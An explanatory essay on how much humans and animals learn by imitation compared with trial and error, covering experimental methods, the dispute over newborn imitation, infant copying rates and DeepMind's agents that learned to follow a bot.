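# How much humans and other animals learn by imitation, and what this says about copying as a route to competence

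## What counts as imitation and what counts as trial and error

Humans and other animals learn skills partly by trying things out and partly from others, and researchers disagree about the proportions. Richard Sutton, a founder of the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that imitation plays almost no part in how children learn. He infers that mimicking people is the wrong starting point for AI systems. But the psychologists Meltzoff and Williamson (2013), in *Imitation*, call imitation foundational to child development, and they point to engineers who are designing robots to learn as babies do, by imitating experts.

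Some of this disagreement is about what "imitation" means. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Imitation* (2021), notes that people have applied the word to edible butterflies that look like inedible ones and to diners who choose the same restaurant. The ethologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan complained in 1900 that it was used too loosely. Most specialists now use it in a quite narrow sense, though a few still use it for every way in which one individual comes to behave like another. "Copying" is a handier word for the broad idea of reproducing something another individual did, whether the movement or only the result.

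### One box, several learners

Take a box with a sticker inside and a latch that holds the lid shut. Ana, who is three, wants the sticker.

If nobody has shown her anything, she shakes the box, bangs it, tugs at the lid and eventually knocks the latch upward, and the lid opens. Next time she tries the latch sooner. This is trial-and-error learning, which means trying actions and keeping those that have good consequences. Edward Thorndike studied it at the end of the nineteenth century with cats in puzzle boxes. As the magazine Nautilus recounts, he plotted how a cat's escape time fell as it repeated the same puzzle. He also let cats, dogs and chicks watch others escape first, but they seemed to gain very little from it.

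Now suppose Ana's aunt opens the box in front of her by hooking a forefinger under the latch, flipping it up and raising the lid. Anything Ana learns from this is social learning, which means any learning helped by observing or interacting with another individual or its products. It would also be social learning if Ana learned something from finding the box after her aunt had left it open. But Ana could learn quite different things from watching her aunt.

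Ana might notice only that her aunt's hand went to the latch. Now interested in the latch, she pokes it, twists it and pushes it sideways until it lifts. Psychologists call this stimulus enhancement. Another individual's handling of an object draws the learner to it, and the learner then works out alone what to do with it. Nearly all of Ana's learning here is still trial and error, because the demonstration only narrowed down where to try.

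She might instead notice that the latch goes up and the lid then opens, and open it with a spoon handle or the heel of her hand. This is emulation, or using one's own method to reproduce another's result. The idea came from a 1987 experiment in which Michael Tomasello and colleagues let chimpanzees watch another chimpanzee rake in food with a stick. The observers were more likely to rake than chimpanzees that had seen no demonstration, but they did not pick up the demonstrator's two-step technique. Researchers have since used the term both for copying a result and for learning how the parts of a task affect one another, as Horner and Whiten (2005) point out in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. In one variant, called object movement reenactment, the learner makes the object move the way she saw it move.

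Or she might hook her own forefinger under the latch and flip it. Only this is imitation in the narrow sense, which means learning to perform an action by seeing it done, so that the form of the movement matches. Heyes gives the example of a baboon that picks up a stick with a power grip, all four fingers curled towards the palm, after which a second baboon picks up a stick too. Whichever stick it chose, the second baboon may have been imitating if it used the power grip, but almost certainly was not if it used its fingertips and thumb. Imitation also comes in degrees. An animal that uses its head because the demonstrator (the individual whose behaviour it copies) used its head has copied something about body movement, though far less than an impressionist who copies a politician's facial expressions. If the aunt first taps the lid for no reason and Ana taps it too, that is overimitation,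 which means copying steps that visibly do nothing towards the goal.

Unlike all of these, teaching concerns what the demonstrator does. The aunt teaches if she changes her behaviour so that Ana will learn, for example by slowing down, turning the box to give Ana a better view, or guiding her finger to the latch. Ana may then imitate, emulate or just take an interest in the latch. According to Heyes (2012), many scientists suppose that humans learn from others mainly through teaching and imitation and so differ in kind from other animals. She thinks this kind of assumption has discouraged people from looking for what social and solitary learning have in common.

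Most real episodes of learning mix imitation with trial and error. An emulator can tinker until her objects look like the demonstrator's. Heyes observes that someone copying a sound can similarly vary her own voice until it matches what she remembers hearing. In both cases the learner gets the target from another person and reaches it by trial and error, so "learned by copying" and "learned by practice" each describe only part of what happened.

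To imitate, a learner must turn the sight of another's movement into commands to her own muscles. How she does this is known as the correspondence problem. It is harder to explain when she cannot see herself make the movement, as with a facial expression, because she cannot compare her own face with the one she is copying. This problem is one reason psychologists have taken such care to distinguish imitation from similar forms of learning.

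### Telling the mechanisms apart

If Ana opens the box after her aunt has opened it, that is only weak evidence of imitation. She might have managed anyway, or the latch might permit only one method. Experimenters usually address this with a two-action test, which uses a task with two methods that give the same reward. They show one method to one group and the other method to a second group, then see whether each group favours the method it saw. Both demonstrations draw attention to the same object, so stimulus enhancement cannot explain a difference between the groups. Experimenters often add a third group that sees no demonstration, as Horner et al. (2006) did with chimpanzees and a food box, to estimate how many animals would have solved the task unaided, and by which method.

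Horner and Whiten ran a version with twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The food lay behind a small door that could be lifted or slid. The median animal lifted the door on 96 per cent of occasions among the six that had watched a person lift it, and on 33 per cent among the six that had watched a person slide it. The box also had a bolt on top, which the demonstrator either pushed out from one end or dragged out from the other, always tapping the opposite end first so that every chimpanzee saw contact with both ends. The same chimpanzees showed no sign of matching the demonstrator's method on the bolt. Most of them discovered that their tool fitted through a gap behind it, and only five ever removed it.

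Young children also combine imitation with techniques of their own. Whiten, Custance and colleagues (1996), in *Imitative learning of artificial fruit processing in children (homo sapiens) and chimpanzees*, built a container with three main parts, each removable in two ways. Children aged two to four imitated the demonstration on two of the parts, but they also achieved the demonstrated results with their own techniques. Chimpanzees relied on their own techniques even more, and imitated elements of the demonstration on one part.

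Lifting a door and sliding it differ in how the door moves as well as how the hand moves. A chimpanzee that lifts the door after seeing it lifted may be copying the hand's movement or the door's, and copying the door's is called object movement reenactment. The cleanest two-action tests vary only the body movement, such as using a power grip or a fingertip grip on the same stick, or the head or the hand to switch on the same light. Heyes calls the two-action test the gold standard, which seems fair for tests of this kind, but tests with doors and bolts need further evidence to show that the animal copied the body movement.

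To test whether a learner needs to see someone perform the action, researchers usually use a ghost control, in which the object moves with no one acting on it. Suppose fishing line pulls Ana's latch up and the lid rises by itself. If she then opens the box as well as a child who watched the aunt, she did not need to see the aunt's finger. Researchers have used such displays since the 1970s, though rarely with apes at first. In *Observational learning in chimpanzees and children studied through 'ghost' conditions*, Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues (2008) remarked that the chimpanzee's reputation as an emulator rested largely on how loosely it copied compared with humans, and much less on direct tests.

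Ghost controls are easy to misread, as a study of squirrel monkeys shows. In *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*, Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013) used a box whose door slid left or right to reveal a mealworm. They trained one monkey in each of two groups (23 monkeys in all) to push the door in one direction, and let the rest watch. Two thirds of the monkeys learned to work the door, and they favoured the direction they had seen. The researchers then tested 35 other monkeys without a live demonstrator. In a group of 13, 54 per cent opened the box at least once, as did 28 per cent of 14 monkeys housed in pairs. The other eight saw the ghost display, in which fishing line moved the door, and none of them opened it.

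Hopper and colleagues proposed that the monkeys' results came from a mixture of object movement reenactment and social facilitation, the boost that an animal gets from company, rather than from imitation. The eight ghost monkeys had been tested alone, whereas over half of a group with no demonstrator got the box open, which suggests how much company matters. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* raises a similar worry about ape research in general. A door that moves by itself removes the companion and any clue to what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, as well as the demonstrator's actions.

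Familiarity with the apparatus matters too. With simple doors, two-year-old children match a push or a pull that they have only seen the door make by itself, whereas great apes open the door without matching the movement, according to the summary in *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*. Even older children can fail when the task is harder. In *The Ghosts in the Computer*, Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford (2011) asked four-year-olds to touch three pictures on a screen in the right order, which they would guess correctly about one time in six. After the computer highlighted a new sequence, children who had already practised this kind of task got it right on the first attempt 43 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 11 per cent for children without that practice. Other children without practice watched a person, and scored 65 per cent when the computer's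 signals agreed with the person's touches and 35 per cent when they did not. A learner who fails with a ghost display may therefore lack experience of the task, the company of another person, or interest. Success is more informative, because it shows that the learner does not need to see a demonstrator's body perform the action.

### Three ways to say how common imitation is

These tests show what a learner can take from a demonstration that an experimenter has arranged. They do not show how much of ordinary learning works that way, and "how much" could mean at least three things:

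- the share of acts that are copies, out of everything the learner does;
- the share of skills whose source is another person, out of all the skills the learner has;
- the share of learning time that goes on watching, out of watching and doing together.

How much of a skill counts as learned from others depends on whether we measure time, acts or source. Heyes reports, from work by Dietrich Stout and other archaeologists, that people today need hundreds of hours of hands-on practice before they can make an Acheulian hand axe, the teardrop-shaped tool of early humans. Suppose, with invented figures of about that size, that a learner watches an expert for 6 hours and strikes stone for 294. Watching takes up 2 per cent of his time. At 100 strikes an hour he makes 29,400 strikes, and if he is reproducing a blow he has just seen in 294 of them, 1 per cent of his strikes are copies. But if he would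 never have arrived at the hand axe alone, the skill is wholly social when measured by its source.

The mix of imitation and trial and error differs for other skills. A child may spend 60 seconds watching thirty bows and 20 seconds making ten of her own, eight of them in return for a bow she has just seen. Or she may discover by herself how to drum on a table, and afterwards drum mostly when her brother does, say 40 times out of 50.

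| Invented example | Acts that are copies | Source is another person | Learning time spent watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a hand axe | 1% | yes | 2% |
| Bowing in greeting | 80% | yes | 75% |
| Drumming on a table | 80% | no | 0% |

All three measures have problems, and none is the correct one. Counting copied acts requires a rule about how soon an act must follow another, and how closely it must resemble it, to count as a copy. The share of skills learned by imitation depends on how skills are divided (eating with a spoon could count as one skill or five) and on a guess about what the learner would have discovered alone. Time is the easiest to record, but a minute of watching may save the learner a week of trial and error or no time at all.

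Much of the psychologists' case is about where behaviour comes from and whether imitation is a faster or safer way to learn it. Meltzoff and Williamson give the example of infants who hold a toy telephone to their ear and talk into it. Parents do not train infants to do this with rewards, and children in a culture without telephones might bang or chew the toy instead. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* repeats a related argument, that imitation is faster than having a caretaker shape behaviour through reward and safer than trial and error by the child. Both points could hold even if children spent nearly all their waking hours experimenting. Sutton, by contrast, makes a claim about what infants do and how they spend their time, describing them waving their hands and moving their eyes about with no example to follow.

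How much imitation a researcher finds in human technology also depends on the definition. The same observations will show it nearly everywhere if all social learning counts, but much less if only matched body movements do. Meltzoff and Williamson credit imitation with passing the knowledge of stone tools and fire from one generation to the next. Heyes, who defines imitation narrowly, thinks it is poorly suited to this, because making a hand axe depends on where and how hard the hammer hits the stone and hardly at all on the maker's posture. She gives imitation a larger role in gestures and rituals, where the body movement itself is what matters.

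### The same distinction in machines

In machine learning, imitation learning means training a system to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. An engineer might record what a driver saw and how she turned the wheel, then adjust the system until it turns the wheel as she did. Two stages of training a language model are also forms of imitation learning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, using text written mostly by humans. In supervised fine-tuning, it is trained further on chosen examples of good answers.

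Reinforcement learning, the machine form of trial and error, trains a system on the rewards from its own actions. In imitation learning, the training data contain the demonstrator's output and the system moves towards it, whereas in reinforcement learning the system gets only a score for what it did and has to find better actions by trying them. Sutton's complaint also involves continual learning, lasting learning that happens during normal activity and not only in a separate training phase.

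"Imitation" has a looser meaning here than in Heyes's work. A language model learns from finished text, without any record of the hand or mouth movements that produced it. It also doesn't face the correspondence problem, because the text it copies is made of the same pieces as the text it produces. Ana does face that problem, because watching her aunt's finger doesn't show her which muscles to move.

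## Where the ability to imitate comes from

The correspondence problem is hardest when imitators cannot see the part of their own body they must move. When a father sticks his tongue out at his three-week-old daughter, she sees a pink shape appear below his nose. To copy him, she must push out her own tongue, which she has never seen and knows only by feel, and the sight of his tongue does not resemble the feeling of hers.

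Psychologists disagree about how children come to solve this problem. Meltzoff and others hold that infants are born with a mechanism for converting the sight of another person's action into a command for the same action, which they call active intermodal matching. Heyes and others hold that infants have to learn the conversion, one action at a time. Researchers have tested newborns since the 1970s and still disagree about whether they imitate. Clear evidence on this should settle the matter, because newborns have had almost no time to learn.

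### Tests on newborns

In 1977 Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants aged 12 to 21 days copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their fingers. One of their two studies had only six infants. In the other, the babies sucked a dummy while they watched, so they could respond only after the demonstration ended. Jean Piaget, whose theory of child development was then dominant, had argued that such imitation starts months later. In 1982 another team reported that babies copied facial expressions in their first few days. Many psychologists concluded that humans can imitate from birth, and built theories of social development on that idea.

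Some laboratories replicated the result and others could not. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest test to follow the same babies over time. The researchers showed 106 infants eleven displays at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Nine displays were gestures: tongue protrusion, mouth opening, a happy face, a sad face, an extended index finger, a grasping hand and three sounds. The other two were objects that moved roughly like a tongue and a mouth, a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening. Each display lasted a minute, alternating 15 seconds of demonstration with 15 seconds of stillness. Scorers counted how often the infants made each of the nine gestures. After excluding babies who slept or cried, the researchers had 64 infants for the analysis over time and between 77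 and 90 at each age.

Oostenbroek and colleagues needed so many displays because a baby may stick her tongue out simply because something interesting is happening. If she is imitating, she should do it more when she sees a tongue than when she sees something else. Earlier studies had often used only one alternative, most commonly mouth opening. With that comparison alone, Oostenbroek and colleagues would also have reported imitation, because at 1 week and at 9 weeks infants stuck out their tongues significantly more at a tongue than at an opening mouth. When they compared the tongue with the happy face, they found no significant difference at any age. The study tested nine gestures at four ages, which gave 36 chances to find imitation. In 14 of these, infants made the matching gesture significantly more often than they made it in response to at least one other display, but in none was the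 difference significant for all ten other displays.

Over the nine weeks, infants stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at the objects, the hands or the sounds, but not significantly more than at an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. A weak tendency to imitate could fail the strict requirement of beating all ten, but these results do not look much like weak imitation. Perhaps moving faces in general make babies stick out their tongues, although Oostenbroek and colleagues point out that the babies did not respond in the same way to an adult making sounds.

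Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the babies had imitated tongue protrusion after all. The thirteen authors, all prominent researchers on newborn imitation, argued that design choices had hidden the effect. A reply, *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), rejects the reanalysis as "statistically liberal" and devised after the results were known. It also reports that the babies' imitation scores did not predict their later social behaviour, which they should have done if newborn imitation were the foundation of social understanding.

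If poor design hides the effect, studies with better designs should find more of it. Davis, Redshaw and colleagues (2021), in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, checked this by combining 336 results from 26 papers on babies up to six weeks old. On average, babies made a gesture more often when they saw it than when they did not, by 0.68 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium to large effect. But most of the results clustered around zero, and some very large ones pulled up the average. The least precise studies tended to report the largest effects, as would happen if small studies that found nothing had stayed unpublished. Earlier reviewers had blamed failures to find imitation on thirteen features of method, such as how long the demonstration lasted and how the adult held the baby. None of these explained why the results varied. Differences between laboratories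 did, with six of sixteen research groups consistently finding imitation.

Those six groups may share some technique that nobody has written down. Or newborns may not imitate, and the positive results may come from researchers' expectations and their freedom in analysing the data. Some studies counted gestures, for example, while others measured their duration or sorted them into matches and mismatches. Davis and colleagues also describe a pilot study of 48 infants that Meltzoff and Moore mentioned in 1992. The babies often responded to the second adult they saw by making the first adult's gesture. Meltzoff and Moore gave no figures for this and then ran a new study, which produced a positive result.

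Allegiance could affect the sceptics too. All seven researchers who wrote the meta-analysis had worked on the 2016 study, which supplied 225 of the 336 results. They recommend that laboratories with no stake in the question repeat the experiment together, or that opponents run a joint study with a neutral referee.

Even firm evidence that newborns copy tongue protrusion would only weakly support the idea of a general mechanism, which should work for other gestures too. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* also reviews simpler explanations. An approaching tongue may look like a nipple and trigger a sucking reflex, though a reflex should not be delayed until the demonstration is over. Or babies may stick out their tongues to explore whatever interests them. The psychologist Susan Jones found that they also do it in response to bright lights and music, and such exploration could easily come after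 a delay.

Supporters of inborn imitation also point to mirror neurons, brain cells first found in macaques that respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. But the cells could acquire this link between seeing and doing through learning, so their existence does not show that the link is inborn. The evidence from young monkeys is no stronger than that from babies. Davis and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the published data on 163 newborn macaques that found no significant evidence of imitation.

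### Copying some actions before others

Infants do learn to imitate eventually. In Jones's *Imitation in Infancy* (2007), parents of 162 infants aged 6 to 20 months performed four actions from a set of eight, each for up to three minutes, and encouraged the infants to copy them. Jones compared how many infants produced an action while their parent demonstrated it with how many did so while their parent demonstrated something else. She found no mimicry (reproducing the movement) at 6 months. It appeared slowly through most of the second year, and at different ages for different actions.

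This is a problem for the theory that infants are born with one mechanism for converting sight into movement. Such a mechanism should let a baby copy any action she can already perform and is willing to copy. But the infants may not yet have mastered some of the movements, so Jones (2012), in *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, picked two that almost any toddler can make. She showed 160 children aged between 1 and 2½ an adult bending an arm so that the elbow stuck out, and moving the bent elbow sideways to hit a plastic cup. Each child saw the movements 18 times. Almost no child under two imitated either of them. At first, the younger children only emulated, reproducing the outcome but not the movement.

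Jones suggests that imitation is probably a name for several ways of combining different kinds of knowledge, some of which develop during the first two years. If she is right, children don't start to imitate at a single age. For example, a child might copy someone clapping months before being able to copy someone touching their elbow.

### Linking what is seen with what is done

Heyes has a theory of how the pieces develop, called associative sequence learning. Take Ana as a baby, learning to copy an opening hand:

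1. At first, nothing in Ana's brain connects the sight of an opening hand with the command that opens her own.
2. She often opens her hand while looking at it. The sight and the command occur together, and her brain links them by the same kind of learning that leads a dog to expect food when it hears a tin being opened.
3. When the link is strong enough, the sight of someone else's hand opening activates Ana's own command.
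4. To copy a longer action, she learns the order of the movements by watching, and uses the links she already has to produce each one.

The sight has to accompany the movement fairly reliably, so the link would stay weak if Ana saw hands opening just as often when her own was still. Links can also form between actions that don't match. If adults always shut their eyes when Ana opened her mouth, she would come to associate opening her mouth with the sight of closing eyes. On this theory, babies learn to imitate because the movements they see while they act are mostly the same as their own.

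A baby can see her own hands, but to see her own face she needs a mirror or an adult who copies her. When she opens her mouth and her aunt does the same, the baby sees what she has just done. According to *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants*, adults often copy babies during the first year, which gives babies a chance to learn what their own actions look like.

The theory therefore predicts that babies whose parents copy them more will become better imitators. De Klerk, Lamy‐Yang and Southgate (2018), in *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy*, found some support for this. Four-month-olds whose mothers tended to imitate their facial expressions showed more facial mimicry. This need not conflict with Jones's failure to find mimicry at six months, because de Klerk and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the muscles,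 which can reveal much slighter responses than the visible actions Jones counted.

For *Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated*, Essler, Becher and colleagues (2023) followed infants for a year at LMU Munich. The more mothers imitated their infants at 14 months, the better the infants imitated at 18 months. Infants whose mothers had responded more sensitively to them at 6 months also became better imitators, according to the researchers' statistical model because those mothers imitated them more at 14 months. Markus Paulus, one of the researchers, argues in LMU's *Origin of cultural learning* that the ability to imitate is itself a product of cultural learning.

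The Munich result shows the right order of events but not that one caused the other. A baby who already copies a lot may encourage her mother to copy back, or the two may share traits that make both imitate more. To test these possibilities, an experimenter would have to choose which infants get copied. Somogyi and Esseily (2014), in *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants*, did this on a small scale. An adult copied some infants during play, played with others without copying them, and left others to play alone. The infants then watched a demonstration of how to fetch a toy with a rake. Those the adult had copied learned best, and those who had played alone learned nothing from the demonstration.

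This shows that being copied can help an infant learn from a demonstration soon afterwards. But one play session seems too short to build many new links between sight and movement. The infants more likely paid closer attention to someone who had just copied them. A better test of Heyes's theory would have adults copy one of the infants' facial movements for weeks but not another, then check whether the infants had improved at imitating only the first.

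### Rewarding children for copying

Earlier psychologists thought that reward could teach imitation. In 1941 Neal Miller and John Dollard described rats that learned to follow a leader rat through a maze because following led to food. In 1967 Donald Baer and colleagues trained three children with severe learning disabilities who did not imitate. The experimenter performed a simple action, guided the child's body through it and gave the child food, then gradually stopped guiding. After training on many actions, the children began to copy new ones the first time they saw them, including some that never earned them food. When food stopped depending on copying, they copied all the actions less.

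This copying generalised only partly, although it looks like a general skill learned through reward. In a 1971 study, Baer and two colleagues trained children on different kinds of action, such as small movements, large movements and short sounds. The children copied new examples of the kinds they had practised, but not other kinds. We also don't know what the reward taught them. Children who copy a new arm movement may already have linked seeing it with doing it, from years of watching their own arms, and may have learned only that copying is rewarded. When the experimenter raised her own arm and then immediately moved the child's, the child also got the sort of paired experience that Heyes's theory requires.

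### Artificial agents that learned to follow

Researchers can train an artificial agent starting from a network that has no experience. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to move around a simulated landscape dotted with coloured spheres. An agent gained a point for entering a sphere in the right order and lost one for entering a wrong sphere. The order changed between episodes, and the agent had to work it out. With five spheres there are 24 possible circuits, and the agent could follow the correct one in either direction, so a guess had a one in twelve chance of being right. A scripted bot that knew the order moved around the same landscape.

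Bhoopchand and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than imitation learning, so they never gave the network the bot's actions as targets. An agent that happened to follow the bot collected more points, so training strengthened following, as it would any other behavior that earned points.

To measure how much the agent depended on the bot, they compared its scores with the bot present throughout ($A_{full}$), present for the first half ($A_{half}$) and absent ($A_{solo}$). They divided by the bot's own score, $E$:

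$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{full}-A_{solo}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{half}-A_{solo}}{E}$$

Suppose the bot scores 20. An agent that can only follow scores 20 with the bot, 10 when the bot leaves halfway and 0 alone, so $CT$ is 0.75. If the agent remembers the route after the bot leaves, it scores 20, 20 and 0, and $CT$ is 1. If it can find the route unaided, it scores 20 in all three cases, and $CT$ is 0.

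In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent went through all of these stages. It wandered, then learned to follow the bot, then learned to remember the route after the bot had gone. Finally it learned to try different orders by itself until it found the right one, and its circuits of the spheres became slightly more efficient than the bot's. The agent had learned to copy by trial and error, and copying then made its later trial and error more productive. Agents that trained without a bot never got this far, because they lost so many points by guessing that they learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

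When the researchers kept making the worlds harder, the agent went on relying on the bot. They gave it a version of the two-action test, in which the bot went round the spheres in one of the two rewarded directions. Over 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. It could also learn from a human's route, although the tests used recordings of a single team member, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the paper.

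Reward alone was not enough for the agent to learn to imitate. During training, the network also had to predict where the bot was relative to the agent, and without this task the agent ignored the bot and scored nothing. It also scored nothing without a memory. The prediction task taught the network to keep track of the bot but not to do what the bot did, so the copying itself still came from reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the effect of this task to the tendency of very young infants to attend to the movements of living things. Infants may similarly need some inborn interest in people to learn to imitate them, even if they are not born able to imitate.

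The earlier version of the paper describes the agent as having to solve the correspondence problem, but the agent faces a much easier form of the problem than a baby copying someone who sticks out their tongue. The agent can copy the bot by going where it goes, which takes no fine control of movement, and can sense the distance between them as it moves. Bhoopchand and colleagues did not find out whether the agent remembered the path or the order of the spheres, and remembering either would not be imitation in the narrow sense.

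The agent also copied mistakes. If the bot took a wrong route, the agent followed and kept taking that route after the bot had gone. It had trained only with near-perfect demonstrators, so it had no reason to learn when not to copy. The researchers expect that training with a mixture of good and bad demonstrators would make it more selective.

The agent shows that trial and error can produce copying when good demonstrators are around and the learner attends to them, but the researchers do not offer it as a direct model of how children develop. Whether infants learn this way depends partly on what rewards them. They get no explicit score for matching a facial expression, though an adult's smile might serve as a reward. Heyes's theory requires no reward, only that infants see an action while performing it. Either account would fit Sutton's claim that imitation is not a basic process, though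 children could still rely heavily on imitation once they had learned it.

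## How often young children copy, and what they copy

Sutton's claim is partly about how infants spend their time, and researchers can check that part by counting how often infants imitate. Recordings from the first year show babies copying adults at most a couple of dozen times an hour, and usually far less often. For the second year, parents report that their children learn one or two new behaviours a day by imitation. The first figure includes every match and the second only behaviour new to the child, so the two do not conflict, but neither is precise.

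### Babies in the first year

Kokkinaki and Kugiumutzakis (2000) recorded 15 parents with their babies every two weeks, from two to six months of age. Parents matched one of their baby's sounds two or three times in each ten-minute session, while babies matched a parent's sound about once in 20 to 30 minutes. *Emotion and imitation in early infant-parent interaction* (Kokkinaki, 1998) also found that parents copied more than babies did, based on 540 home recordings of 30 Greek and Scottish infants with their mothers and fathers.

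Pawlby (1977) watched eight infants every week from about four to ten months of age and counted all kinds of behaviour. Parents copied their infants about seven times in ten minutes, while infants copied their parents once or twice. The infants mostly matched what their mothers did with objects, and did not match their sounds. Some of the matches with objects were probably emulation.

The most detailed count is in *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation* (Long, Oller and Bowman, 2019), which used 36 recordings of six infants in a laboratory playroom, at about 3, 6 and 10 months. Long labelled all 6,474 sounds the infants made and heard some degree of imitation in 299, just under 5 per cent. The recordings averaged 19 minutes, so the infants made nine or ten sounds a minute and a possible copy about 26 times an hour. Long and colleagues give an average of about 10 an hour,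 ranging from 1 to 22 across the six infants. This figure seems to count only the 108 examples they kept for a listening test, after dropping others for reasons such as noise or overlapping voices.

In the listening test, 18 people heard 166 pairs of adult and infant sounds and rated how imitative the infant's sound was, from 0 to 100. The pairs included 58 that Long had chosen because the infant was clearly not imitating. The listeners agreed fairly well with one another, but they judged imitation more strictly than Long did. She had picked 48 pairs as highly imitative, and only about eight averaged above 80.

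| Recordings | Age | Behaviour counted | Infant copies parent, per hour | Parent copies infant, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokkinaki and Kugiumutzakis | 2–6 months | sounds | 2–3 | 12–18 |
| Pawlby | 4–10 months | all kinds | 6–12 | about 42 |
| Long and colleagues | 3–10 months | sounds | 10–26 | not counted |

Other recordings also show that infants copy less than adults do. *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages* reviews studies of children from 2 to 21 months, in which caregivers copied infants more often than the reverse. *Vocal imitation between mothers and infants* (2021) covers nine pairs when the infants were between 6 and 14 months old, and neither mothers nor infants copied much. The mothers responded to three quarters of their infants' sounds, but rarely by repeating them.

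Even these low counts probably include coincidences. A baby has a small stock of sounds and gestures, and adults who play with her use many of the same ones. In Jones's study of eight actions, two thirds of six-month-olds tapped the table while a parent tapped it, but they were just as likely to tap while the parent did something else. Jones suspects that chance also explains the few sound matches that Kokkinaki and Kugiumutzakis recorded.

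A child may also match an adult's action for a reason other than seeing it. Jones and Yoshida (2006) filmed a girl called Yo every week from 3 to 16 months. When Yo happened to raise both arms, her mother would say "Bonsai!" After several sessions, Yo would raise her arms when her mother said the word and raised her own. Yo had learned to respond to the word, although she appeared to be imitating. For a long time, she did not respond when her mother raised her arms in silence.

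Coincidences and learned cues make the counts too high, but a recording misses any copying that happens after the camera stops. If Ana watches her aunt stir a pot and stirs her bath water that evening, a ten-minute recording will not catch it. Sutton's case is fairly strong for the first year, when babies seem to do very little immediate copying, but these recordings don't measure how much babies take from adults and use later.

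### One or two new behaviours a day

Barr and Hayne (2003) estimated from parents' reports that children aged 12 to 18 months learn one or two new behaviours a day by imitation. The figure now appears in textbooks and on *Imitation Learning*, a page of Barr's laboratory at Georgetown University.

Parents can see far more of a child's day than a researcher can, but it is hard for them to judge whether a behaviour is new and whether the child learned it by watching someone. She may have tried it at day care last week, or discovered it by herself. Parents who know that a researcher is interested in imitation will also look out for it. Long and colleagues mention that some parents in their laboratory said their infants imitated often, but the researchers had not checked these claims against the infants' actual rates of imitation.

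Parents can also undercount copying, since a child who copies something two days after seeing it elsewhere may seem to have invented it. But overcounting is probably the bigger problem, because people who are looking for copies tend to find them.

At one or two a day, a child would learn 365 to 730 behaviours a year by imitation, or about 180 to 365 over the six months that Barr and Hayne's figure covers. That is very few compared with everything a toddler does. Karen Adolph and colleagues counted more than 2,000 steps in an hour of toddlers' free play.

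It would be more useful to compare the number of behaviours the child learns by imitation with the total number she learns, but we don't know that total. If she learns 4 new behaviours a day altogether, imitation supplies between a quarter and a half of them, but if she learns 40, it supplies only 2.5 to 5 per cent. A reliable total would be hard to get, since it depends on how behaviours are divided up. Barr and Hayne's figure therefore shows that toddlers regularly learn new behaviour by imitation, but not what share of their learning comes from it.

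### Learning from a single session

Toddlers can learn by imitation much faster than one or two behaviours a day when someone arranges a demonstration for them. Meltzoff (1988), in *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, tested this with 36 infants aged 14 months. Twelve of them watched an experimenter do six things:

- pull a toy dumbbell apart
- fold down a hinged flap
- press a button that set off a beeper
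- shake an egg that rattled
- make a toy bear dance on a string
- lean forward and touch a light panel with the forehead, which lit it up.

In each 20-second demonstration, the experimenter repeated the action three times. The infants could not reach the objects, so they could not practise. They came back a week later and had 20 seconds with each object. Psychologists use the term "deferred imitation" for copying after a delay like this.

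Meltzoff used two control groups to find out what infants would do with the objects without seeing the acts to be copied. Twelve infants saw no demonstration. Another twelve saw the experimenter handle the same objects and produce similar effects by other means, such as touching the sides of the light panel while working a hidden foot switch. If the infants had merely become interested in the panel because they saw someone use it, which is called stimulus enhancement, this second group should have done as well as the infants who saw the forehead touch.

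The infants who had seen the actions produced 3.4 of the six on average, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 in the other two groups. Eight of the twelve touched the panel with their foreheads (Meltzoff also counted near misses), and none of the other 24 did. Those eight took about three seconds on average from first touching the panel, which left little time for trial and error. The comparison groups matter because infants may do some actions without having seen them. Ten of the twelve pressed the button, but 17 of the other 24 did too, though only one made the bear dance.

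After two minutes of watching, these infants produced about two more actions than they would have otherwise, roughly what parents in Barr and Hayne's study reported for a whole day. The measures differ somewhat, because most 14-month-olds can already pull and fold things, and only the forehead touch was clearly new. Still, memory does not seem to be the reason toddlers copy only one or two new behaviours a day. They may see few new actions that they are able to copy, or they may not want to copy most of what they see.

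The forehead result has been replicated, though with a smaller effect. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) found that 46 per cent of infants who had seen the forehead touch copied it from memory, while 2 of 41 did it without a demonstration.

Oddly, many infants manage this at 14 months, yet almost no child under two in Jones's 2012 experiments copied simple elbow movements. Most children in these experiments did not even raise their forearms until well into their third year. Perhaps toddlers know much more about their heads than about their elbows. Whatever the reason, success with one striking action does not show a general ability to imitate.

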